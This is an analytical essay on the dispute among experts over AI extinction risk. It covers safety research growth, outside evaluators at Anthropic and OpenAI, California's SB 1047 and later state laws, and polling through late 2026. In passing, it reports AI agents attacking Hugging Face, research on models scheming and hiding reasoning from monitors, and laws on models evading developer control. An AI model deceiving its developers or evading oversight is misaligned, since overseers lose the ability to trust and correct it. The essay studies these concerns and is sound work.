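Waiting resolved much of the climate dispute, because the temperature kept rising as the specialists had predicted, but it won't resolve the dispute over extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10 percent and another puts it at zero. If the decade passes safely, an observer who began with even odds between them would still give the first person a 47 percent chance of being right, because the first person had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 100 percent. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to settle the dispute. The two sides therefore have to argue over lesser events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and they disagree about what those events mean.

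The dispute between Drexler and Smalley over nanotechnology is the closest precedent in this respect, since they also argued about machines that didn't exist. It ended when funding moved elsewhere and people lost interest. The AI dispute is less likely to end that way, because companies are spending enormous sums to build the systems in dispute.

Scientists in the earlier disputes also had easier access to evidence. Geneticists could expose flies or mice to a chemical in their own laboratories, and many countries kept temperature records. But AI companies hold the most capable models, the details of their training and the records of what went wrong in tests. Hinton has left Google, LeCun has left Meta and Bengio works at a university and a nonprofit, so the most eminent people on both sides depend partly on what companies choose to disclose. An observer might therefore learn more from a junior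 engineer with access to the test records than from a Turing Award winner without it.

AI is also changing much faster than the subjects of the earlier disputes. Wilson's critics could repeat their objections for 25 years because ants and people stayed much the same. AI systems went from chatbots to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in about three years. An argument that depends on what AI can't do may be out of date before its opponents finish replying. Even genetic toxicology, which Frickel considers unusually quick, took seven years to go from founding its first society to a federal law.

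## The standing of AI safety within research

If eminent skeptics have less power over research than over laws, AI safety should have gained acceptance among researchers despite LeCun's and Ng's skepticism. Signs of acceptance would include papers at leading conferences, university posts, public funding and researchers outside the movement who use its results.

### Papers, posts and money

The most useful count of papers is in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 meetings of 12 conferences, including the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, and had a language model discard papers that matched a term but weren't about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers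 left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. Safety papers, including those that used both, made up 3.4 percent of all the papers collected.

| Year | Safety and ethics papers | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 | |
| 2021 | 667 | +31% |
| 2022 | 938 | +41% |
| 2023 | 1,181 | +26% |
| 2024 | 1,871 | +58% |
| 2025, without ICML and NeurIPS | 1,275 | |

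The largest rise came the year after Hinton and Bengio issued their warnings, but ChatGPT is again another possible explanation, and machine learning conferences were growing anyway. The conference schedule also raised the 2024 figure. Two of the 12 conferences, the North American and European meetings on language processing, don't take place every year. Both met in 2024, but only the European one met in 2023.

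AI ethics, which had less help from famous prize winners, offers a rough comparison. It produced slightly more papers than AI safety did, though two of the conferences specialize in ethics, which raises its total. The totals cover all six years, so they can't show which subject grew faster after 2023. Still, a concern about AI can apparently get into the leading conferences without the support of someone as prominent as Hinton.

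University posts are harder to count, and the evidence is mostly what professors have noticed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics wrote off alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of language models, compared this attitude to the suspicion people have of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She also said that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students, though a topic's popularity among students doesn't always lead to permanent jobs.

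AI safety also has dedicated conferences. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its second in 2026, and older meetings cover AI ethics and secure machine learning, but none of these is mainly about extinction.

The clearest case of public funding is the 300 million Canadian dollars from two governments for Bengio's LawZero. Governments would be unlikely to give that much to a new nonprofit with an unknown founder, so this is good evidence that one eminent supporter can bring in resources while another eminent researcher objects. But US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, and most safety groups depend on private donors. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, raised commitments of about $71 million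 in the six months to August 2026.

Citations by people outside the movement would be a better sign of acceptance than any of these, but there seems to be no good count of them. The list of contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a weak substitute. It includes people from the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, alongside Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a specialist safety group. The other institutions evidently don't mind appearing next to Apollo. But Bengio chairs the report, so the list partly shows who is willing to work with him.

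### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to find out whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They left out people with only one paper and linked any two authors who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group, was 83.1 percent. Out of every 100 links, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If people had chosen coauthors without regard to group, about 49 in every 100 would have been between the two groups.

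The headline figure probably makes the gap look wider than it is. The percentages are consistent only if everyone counted belongs to one of two sides, but 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network had used terms from both subjects. The calculation must either assign each of these people to a side or omit them, which would leave out the researchers most likely to connect the groups.

Two other measures suggest a moderate separation. Coauthorship links connected 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers in five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the groups, compared with almost 53 percent under shuffled labels. Most of this seemingly fragile concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write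 with nearly everybody.

The two groups have reasons to stay apart. Many ethics researchers share Margaret Mitchell's complaint about priorities. Some engineers answer that a demand for justice is hard to turn into instructions for building a model.

None of this shows whether safety researchers are isolated from the rest of machine learning, the part of the field LeCun and Ng belong to. One detail in the data suggests they aren't, which is that about 87 percent of the authors who had written only on safety appeared just once in six years. In a closed community the same names would keep appearing, whereas this looks more like a subject that many people try. But some of these authors were probably students on their first paper, and any fast-growing subject has many newcomers.

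### A parallel set of institutions

The people who first worried about extinction built their own route into the field. The movement has student groups, web forums, and organizations that give career advice. Members use forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive to judge which problems are urgent, and prize competitions reward work on questions the community has chosen. All of this recruits people and teaches them what good work looks like and whose opinions matter.

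Much of the AI safety community depends on donors. In 2022 a large share of the new money came from the FTX Future Fund, a charity attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt that year. The community kept growing, which suggests that it doesn't depend on any single donor, though it may still depend on a small circle of donors who think alike.

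Applications to MATS, a program that pairs beginners in safety research with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, far outpacing the growth in conference papers. Transformer reports that the program is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. *Building the field of AI safety*, an article written for possible recruits, attributes some of the movement's growth to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate recruiting and training. Because MATS belongs to the movement, its popularity shows that ambitious young people want to work on safety, but it is weaker evidence that professors outside the movement respect the results.

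When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, they usually said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to. These reasons are mostly about convenience and don't include rejection by hostile reviewers, so they don't suggest that skeptics caused the separate institutions. Some researchers may have expected rejection and never submitted anything, as outsiders stayed away from the subfields of eminent life scientists.

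The best defense of working this way is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in most other fields. Someone who expects superhuman AI within two years has little reason to wait for peer review.

Language researchers also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't read the older literature. A more serious criticism concerns research on scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from the people testing it. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers that report such behavior, and they already expected very powerful AI soon. Critics compare them to researchers who 50 years ago hoped to find language in apes and read too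 much into what the apes did. These critics are harder to dismiss because they take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

Transformer is unusually credible on this subject because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, and a publication gains little by criticizing the circle that funds it. Its argument is also consistent with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that new ideas do best when many otherwise unconnected groups take them up. A safety result checked only by its authors' friends has not been tested by unconnected groups.

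The growth of AI safety research reflects both acceptance by the wider field and separation from it. Leading conferences publish the papers, but private donors and the movement's own programs fund and train many of the people who write them.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have gone further than universities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Meta's participation is the most interesting, because Meta is LeCun's former employer and it let a safety group look for the kind of behavior that worries Bengio.

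These arrangements left the companies with a lot of control. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

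In September Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic then gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi goes through their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

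| Company and assessor | Subject | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | NDTV |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement | thezvi |
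| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say | thezvi |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models | thezvi |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | thezvi |

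OpenAI's program is much weaker than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". The published terms support him, though he may hold a grudge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. thezvi sees a more basic gap in that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

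Even so, the subjects in the table go well beyond ordinary quality control. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. This is a small-scale version of the fear behind the extinction argument, so safety research has not won its place in these companies by becoming reliability engineering.

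OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly turned to the movement's own institutions for outside assessment. None of OpenAI's four assessors is a university. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI, and it has hired from organizations close to effective altruism. Anthropic uses a somewhat wider group of evaluators, which also includes the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. But both companies choose their own assessors, and in a small community where assessors and employees know each other, the assessors have trouble looking independent even when everyone behaves well.

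### Other reasons for the growth

The attack on Hugging Face and political pressure explain the timing of these programs in the autumn of 2026 better than the eminence of Hinton and Bengio does. The companies announced them more than three years after the two men's warnings but within four months of the attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI had also promised independent assessments under an agreement with the White House, and that California sued the company in the week of its announcement. The two Turing Award winners may have helped earlier by making such work respectable, so that a group like METR was ready when a company needed one.

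More capable models would probably have increased safety research anyway. In 2015, researchers who wanted to study an AI that deceives its testers had to imagine one, but by 2026 they could run experiments on real models. Capable models also give companies a commercial reason to care about safety, because customers won't trust an agent with their email if it ignores instructions.

Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialized chips, which no university can afford, and OpenAI's typical technical salary is about five times a doctoral student's stipend. Safety researchers therefore have strong reasons to move to companies, where others decide what they may publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If this is typical, company money helps safety research grow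 but holds back some findings that might support the extinction warning.

### Accepting the research without the warning

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of the field that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They point out that this conflicts with the way many safety researchers and organizations talk about their work. Under this definition, Mitchell's research on discrimination is AI safety, and the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured is a division within the field. Whichever definition is used, the paper counts can't show how many authors fear extinction, because someone who stops a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes may never have thought about extinction.

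Ng and LeCun both come close to endorsing safety research while rejecting the warning about extinction. Ng's call for engineers to corral AI systems and LeCun's call for guardrails are safety proposals, whatever they think of self-described safety researchers. The surveys found a similar pattern among less famous researchers. More of them wanted safety work to have higher priority than saw a large chance of disaster.

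This combination is stable because the same experiment can be useful to both camps. If Apollo finds that a model hid its reasoning from OpenAI's monitors, Bengio can take this as an early sign of a system that people might fail to control, while Ng can take it as a defect that engineers found in testing, as they are supposed to. Both would want the company to fix the problem and run the test again.

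## The standing of extinction warnings with governments and the public

Bengio and Ng can both welcome the same safety experiment, but in 2024 they disagreed over a California bill, Senate Bill 1047. Hinton and Bengio lobbied for it, while LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li lobbied against it. Li is a Stanford computer scientist who built the image collection that helped start the deep learning boom, and in 2025 she shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. With such prominent scientists on both sides, Governor Gavin Newsom could have cited one to justify either approving or vetoing the bill.

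### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied only to the largest AI models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), these were models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, plus some expensive retrained versions of them. Their developers would have had four main duties:

1. Protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down every copy under their own control.
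2. Write a safety protocol, follow it, and publish it with trade secrets and similar material removed.
3. Test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and not release it if it did.
4. Hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue.

Under the bill, critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and committed what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

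Extinction isn't on the list, and the bill's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction instead. A legislator who didn't believe in superintelligence could therefore have voted for the bill out of fear of homemade biological weapons. But the bill did reflect part of the warners' argument. The incidents that developers had to report included a model doing things on its own that no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face two years later might well have qualified as such an incident.

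### Two sets of experts

Ng, an early opponent of the bill, told Fortune (2024) in July that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that this bill wasn't one of them. His main objection was that it regulated a technology rather than its applications, when the same model can help a doctor or a criminal. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, replied that if Meta trained a model and al-Qaeda adapted it for terrorism, regulating the application would mean regulating al-Qaeda, which is unlikely to comply. This reply seems right for the few harms that the bill covered. Ng's principle works much better for things like medical software, where the people who build the application are easy to find and want to stay in business.

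In an essay for Fortune, Li (2024) opposed state senator Scott Wiener's AI bill. She argued that developers can't predict every use of their models and would become defensive if they were liable for misuse. She thought the bill's "kill switch" requirement would devastate open-source AI, because nobody wants to build on a program that its maker might delete. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She didn't call extinction impossible, and she offered to help Wiener write a better law.

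Her objection to the kill switch was her weakest, at least against the final text, which legislators amended after her essay appeared. The requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to delete a model from a student's computer. On liability, Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill didn't require anyone to predict every use, only to take reasonable precautions against a few disasters. But her worry about open source was fair. A company that gives a model away can't take it back, so a cautious lawyer might have told it to keep its largest models private.

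The day after Li's essay, four professors wrote to the governor and the leaders of the legislature. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and described themselves as among those who understand these systems best. They wrote about attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons and autonomous agents, but did not use the word "extinction". In reply to investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction, they argued that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for them. That argument is slightly too simple, because audits and paperwork cost money even if the danger is imaginary.

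Bengio (2024) began his answer to Li by expressing "enormous respect" for her work. LeCun was ruder when more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign the bill and Hinton endorsed their letter. VentureBeat reports that LeCun blamed many supporters' "distorted view" on inexperience, naïveté and inflated ideas of how far ahead their employers were. Those reasons might explain why a young engineer at OpenAI would sign, but they can't explain Hinton's endorsement, because he has more experience than LeCun and no longer has an employer.

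Politicians cited the scientists who agreed with them. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, opposed the bill and called Li one of the world's top AI thinkers, according to Astral Codex Ten. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out that the two most cited AI researchers of all time supported it. Two members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), instead cited testimony by the linguist Emily Bender and research on the confusion over terms within AI safety, in a letter to the speaker of the state assembly that named none of the famous opponents. They concluded that the evidence was too thin for such a restrictive law. In this case, disagreement among experts did serve as a reason to wait, which fits the stalemate prediction.

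### Why Newsom vetoed it

The state senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. Wiener weakened it in August after advice from industry, and it then passed the assembly by 48 to 16 and the senate again by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Senate opposition grew even though the bill had become milder, so the summer's campaign against it probably had some effect there.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. As in the earlier example with four gatekeepers, the bill needed everyone's approval, and it failed to get the last one. Overriding the veto required two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 assembly members. The senate had the votes, but the assembly was six short, and California's legislature hadn't overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

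Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the bill but disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI can do. He named no scientist in the message and didn't mention extinction.

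Some of Newsom's objections resemble those of the scientific opponents. Li had called the size threshold arbitrary, and Ng wanted to regulate uses. But Ng and Li worried that the bill would hurt small developers, while Newsom faulted it for not covering small models. Astral Codex Ten suggests that nobody actually held Newsom's position, a claim that is hard to refute. Newsom could also have heard Ng's argument from industry groups. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition complained that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

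Newsom had other reasons to side with the opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired one of his confidants as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, an investor who lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten. Both publications wanted the bill to pass, and Astral Codex Ten relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, so they had reason to blame money. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also reports that observers considered lobbying by technology and venture capital firms a key factor, along with opposition from prominent members of Congress. Newsom was open about the economics too. "I want to maintain our dominance," he said at a technology conference, according to the Los Angeles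 Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

The best evidence that the scientists mattered comes from the winners. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) announced "We won!" and thanked the people who had helped. He listed LeCun as an advocate for open research and said Li and her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians". Most of the others he named were investors, entrepreneurs or executives. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead the search for a replacement for the bill (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Fortune (2024) noted that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million; Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers.

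Li therefore probably had more influence than LeCun or Ng, though Newsom might have vetoed the bill without any of them. Her opposition let him do what much of the industry wanted while appearing to follow science, somewhat as Frederick Seitz's doubts about climate change helped senators from coal states. The comparison is limited, because Li is an expert on AI and Seitz was not an expert on the climate.

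The episode also counts against the skeptics' theory of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies want safety laws to crush their competitors, because three of those companies fought this bill. Anthropic fits the theory better, because it concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned another AI company, also supported the bill.

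### The laws that passed

Newsom's working group consisted of Li; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their report came out in June 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, exactly one year after his veto. The three experts welcomed it as a move toward their principle of "trust but verify" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Economic Security Project, whose affiliate co-sponsored the law, says the law follows the group's recommendations and had support from both parties and from AI companies.

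New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The trade publication The Paypers compares the laws in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Bill or law | Status | Main duties | Outside audits | Source |
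|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety protocol; ability to shut models down; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly from 2026 | California Legislature |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports within 15 days | None | The Paypers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | None | The Paypers |
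| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to the laws in California and New York | Yearly from 2028 | Morrison Foerster |

The second row shows the important change after SB 1047. SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework for handling the danger from its models and penalizes the company for not following it, but doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. A company can therefore comply by following a weak framework. Illinois restored one of the stronger parts of SB 1047, the yearly audit, beginning in 2028.

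The skeptics responded differently. Li opposed the first bill but praised its successor, mostly because the law had moved closer to her position. Ng kept objecting. In the summer of 2025 he criticized New York's bill in The Batch on much the same grounds as he had criticized SB 1047, and he supported a proposal in Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. LeCun kept complaining about regulatory capture but seems to have played a much smaller part in the fights over the later laws.

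A ban on state laws would have helped the skeptics more than another veto, because it would have left supporters of regulation with only Congress to persuade. A state bill needs the approval of every gatekeeper in that state, but without a ban, supporters who lose in one state can try another. A law in one big state is enough to affect all the large AI companies, since they do business everywhere.

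Legislators passed these laws without endorsing the extinction claim. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a threshold far below extinction. It mostly covers familiar kinds of incident, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, but it also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Companies must also report some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Bengio and Hinton have warned of these dangers, which the law addresses at a smaller scale that legislators could accept.

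Constantin points out that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and loss of control. The paragraph is a recital, which explains a law's purpose but doesn't impose duties by itself, so she goes too far in saying that it settled the argument in law. Still, the drafters evidently thought loss of control was credible enough to mention.

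The extinction argument's most eminent supporters left the word "extinction" out of their own letter, so it does not follow that legislators considered the argument and rejected it. The supporters may have thought a claim about bioweapons would win more votes, and Li's essay suggests they were right to expect trouble even with that claim.

### September to November 2026

Extinction became a topic for ordinary politicians two years later, and Coxon, who had won no prizes, did the most to make it one. Coxon's September 8 post resigning from Anthropic got more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and the roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Hinton's departure from Google had also been a major story, but no senator seems to have called for a ban on superintelligence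 that week.

Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence and most of them could then die.

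Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty. Then Amodei called for slower development, as did Altman and Musk.

President Trump at first dismissed the warnings. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three days later, Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were science fiction. But on October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.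 Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had moved from denying the danger to wanting someone to manage it, but he still accepted few limits on the companies.

In the midterm elections on November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but they talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored safety rules did well. The industry's side was well funded, with one network of groups, Leading the Future, reporting that it had raised more than $75 million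 by the spring, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Lichtenberg gives two reasons why Coxon succeeded where better-known people had failed. The first is that the public was already angry. Polls on data centers turned from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, and by September people were ready to hear the worst about the companies that build them. The second is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and it may start by accident, depending on which accounts share a post. The 100 million views are therefore hardly any evidence of whether the claim is true, and an observer updating on expert opinion would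 still have only one resignation and a few colleagues to count.

Eminent people played a smaller part in this by lending the others credibility. Axios cited Hinton's estimate of the odds to show that Hubinger's view wasn't eccentric. Without Hinton, readers could more easily have dismissed Hubinger and his company as strange.

| Who cited them | When | Experts cited | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi | August 2024 | Li | To oppose SB 1047 |
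| Lofgren and Eshoo | August 2024 | Bender and other critics | To argue that the evidence was too thin |
| Wiener's office | September 2024 | Hinton, Bengio | To defend the bill after the veto |
| Newsom's office | September 2024 | Li, Cuéllar, Chayes | To lead work on a replacement |
| Axios | September 2026 | Hinton, Hubinger, Christiano | To show that the fear was common among insiders |
| Constantin | September 2026 | Ng | To report the case against the warnings |
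| Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) | September 2026 | Amodei, Huang | To introduce the two camps |

Euronews introduced its readers to the dispute through two chief executives, one of an AI company and the other of a chip company. Their argument is easier to follow than one about reinforcement learning, but it makes the subject look like a business quarrel. Besides relying on prize winners, Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares, the movement's original outsiders, at their Berkeley office in February.

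### What the polls asked

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, reports this figure and finds more negative than positive opinions in all five surveys it compares.

The figure doesn't mean that 73 percent think a disaster is likely. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in 100 might reasonably be "somewhat concerned", because even that risk is serious. So might someone who has never thought about it but feels it would be odd to tell an interviewer that human survival didn't concern them. The poll also dates from the month Coxon resigned, so it may have measured public alarm near a peak.

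Concern about extinction looks weaker when a survey also asks about other worries about AI. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey, existential risk came last in every demographic group, according to Transformer. The events of 2026 may explain some of the difference from the Quinnipiac poll, but the different questions could explain most of it. Nearly everyone can be concerned about human survival and still rank it below their job, and the two surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. A politician who reads only the Quinnipiac poll would overestimate how many votes depend on extinction risk.

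In an AP-NORC poll from October, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. This is close to what Amodei and Bengio want, but the result doesn't show respondents' reasons. Someone could answer "too fast" because a data center has raised their electricity bill. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent worried about that.

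Wording mattered in the fight over SB 1047 too. Opponents of the bill published a poll with a question so hostile that it caused a small scandal. Supporters and opponents then agreed on a neutral description, and Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians polled with it favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent. Because both sides approved the wording, this result is better evidence than a poll by either side alone. The governor vetoed the bill despite this support.

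People can support a safety law without believing in the danger that inspired it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, and its letter to Newsom was largely about AI copying its members' voices and taking their work. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, observed that some of the actors who supported the bill dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. He urged the safety movement not to join a general campaign against AI.

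Safety advocates disagree about whether to build a popular movement. Transformer quotes the commentator Anton Leicht, who thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First answers that Congress will listen to whoever turns up, and that warnings about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. The March protest outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most, which supports McCoy, as does the election. But if he gets his coalition, it will be even harder to tell from a vote or a poll what people believe about extinction.

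### Attention, concern, legislation and agreement

The prediction that a dissenting movement needs only one eminent faction holds up best for attention. Senators of very different politics now discuss extinction without embarrassment, and LeCun and Ng haven't been able to stop them. But eminence doesn't easily explain the timing, because Hinton and Bengio had been giving the same warnings for more than three years when Coxon, a researcher few people had heard of, reached 100 million people with them. The two Turing Award winners may have been necessary for people to take Coxon seriously, but they clearly weren't sufficient.

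Public concern about extinction from AI is widespread but fairly shallow. Nobody seems to have asked people whether they trust Hinton or LeCun on the question, so the concern can't yet be connected to either man.

The laws fit the prediction that safety work gains acceptance while the extinction claim stays contested. Three states have passed laws requiring companies to plan for catastrophes and report incidents, citing the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The prediction of stalemate fits the states less well, since California passed a weaker law only a year after SB 1047 was defeated. It fits Congress better, which had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. California and New York both acted before the July 2026 incident, so states did not need such an incident to legislate.

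Politicians and experts disagree about how seriously to take the extinction warnings. Within ten days of Coxon's resignation, a president had called the danger a hoax, a Republican senator had called it scary as hell, and Ng had repeated roughly what he told the Senate in 2023. If Congress passed Sanders's ban on superintelligence, that would be strong evidence against the view that governments won't legislate on the extinction claim while experts dispute it. In Transformer's view, strong AI legislation has become much more likely since the election. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
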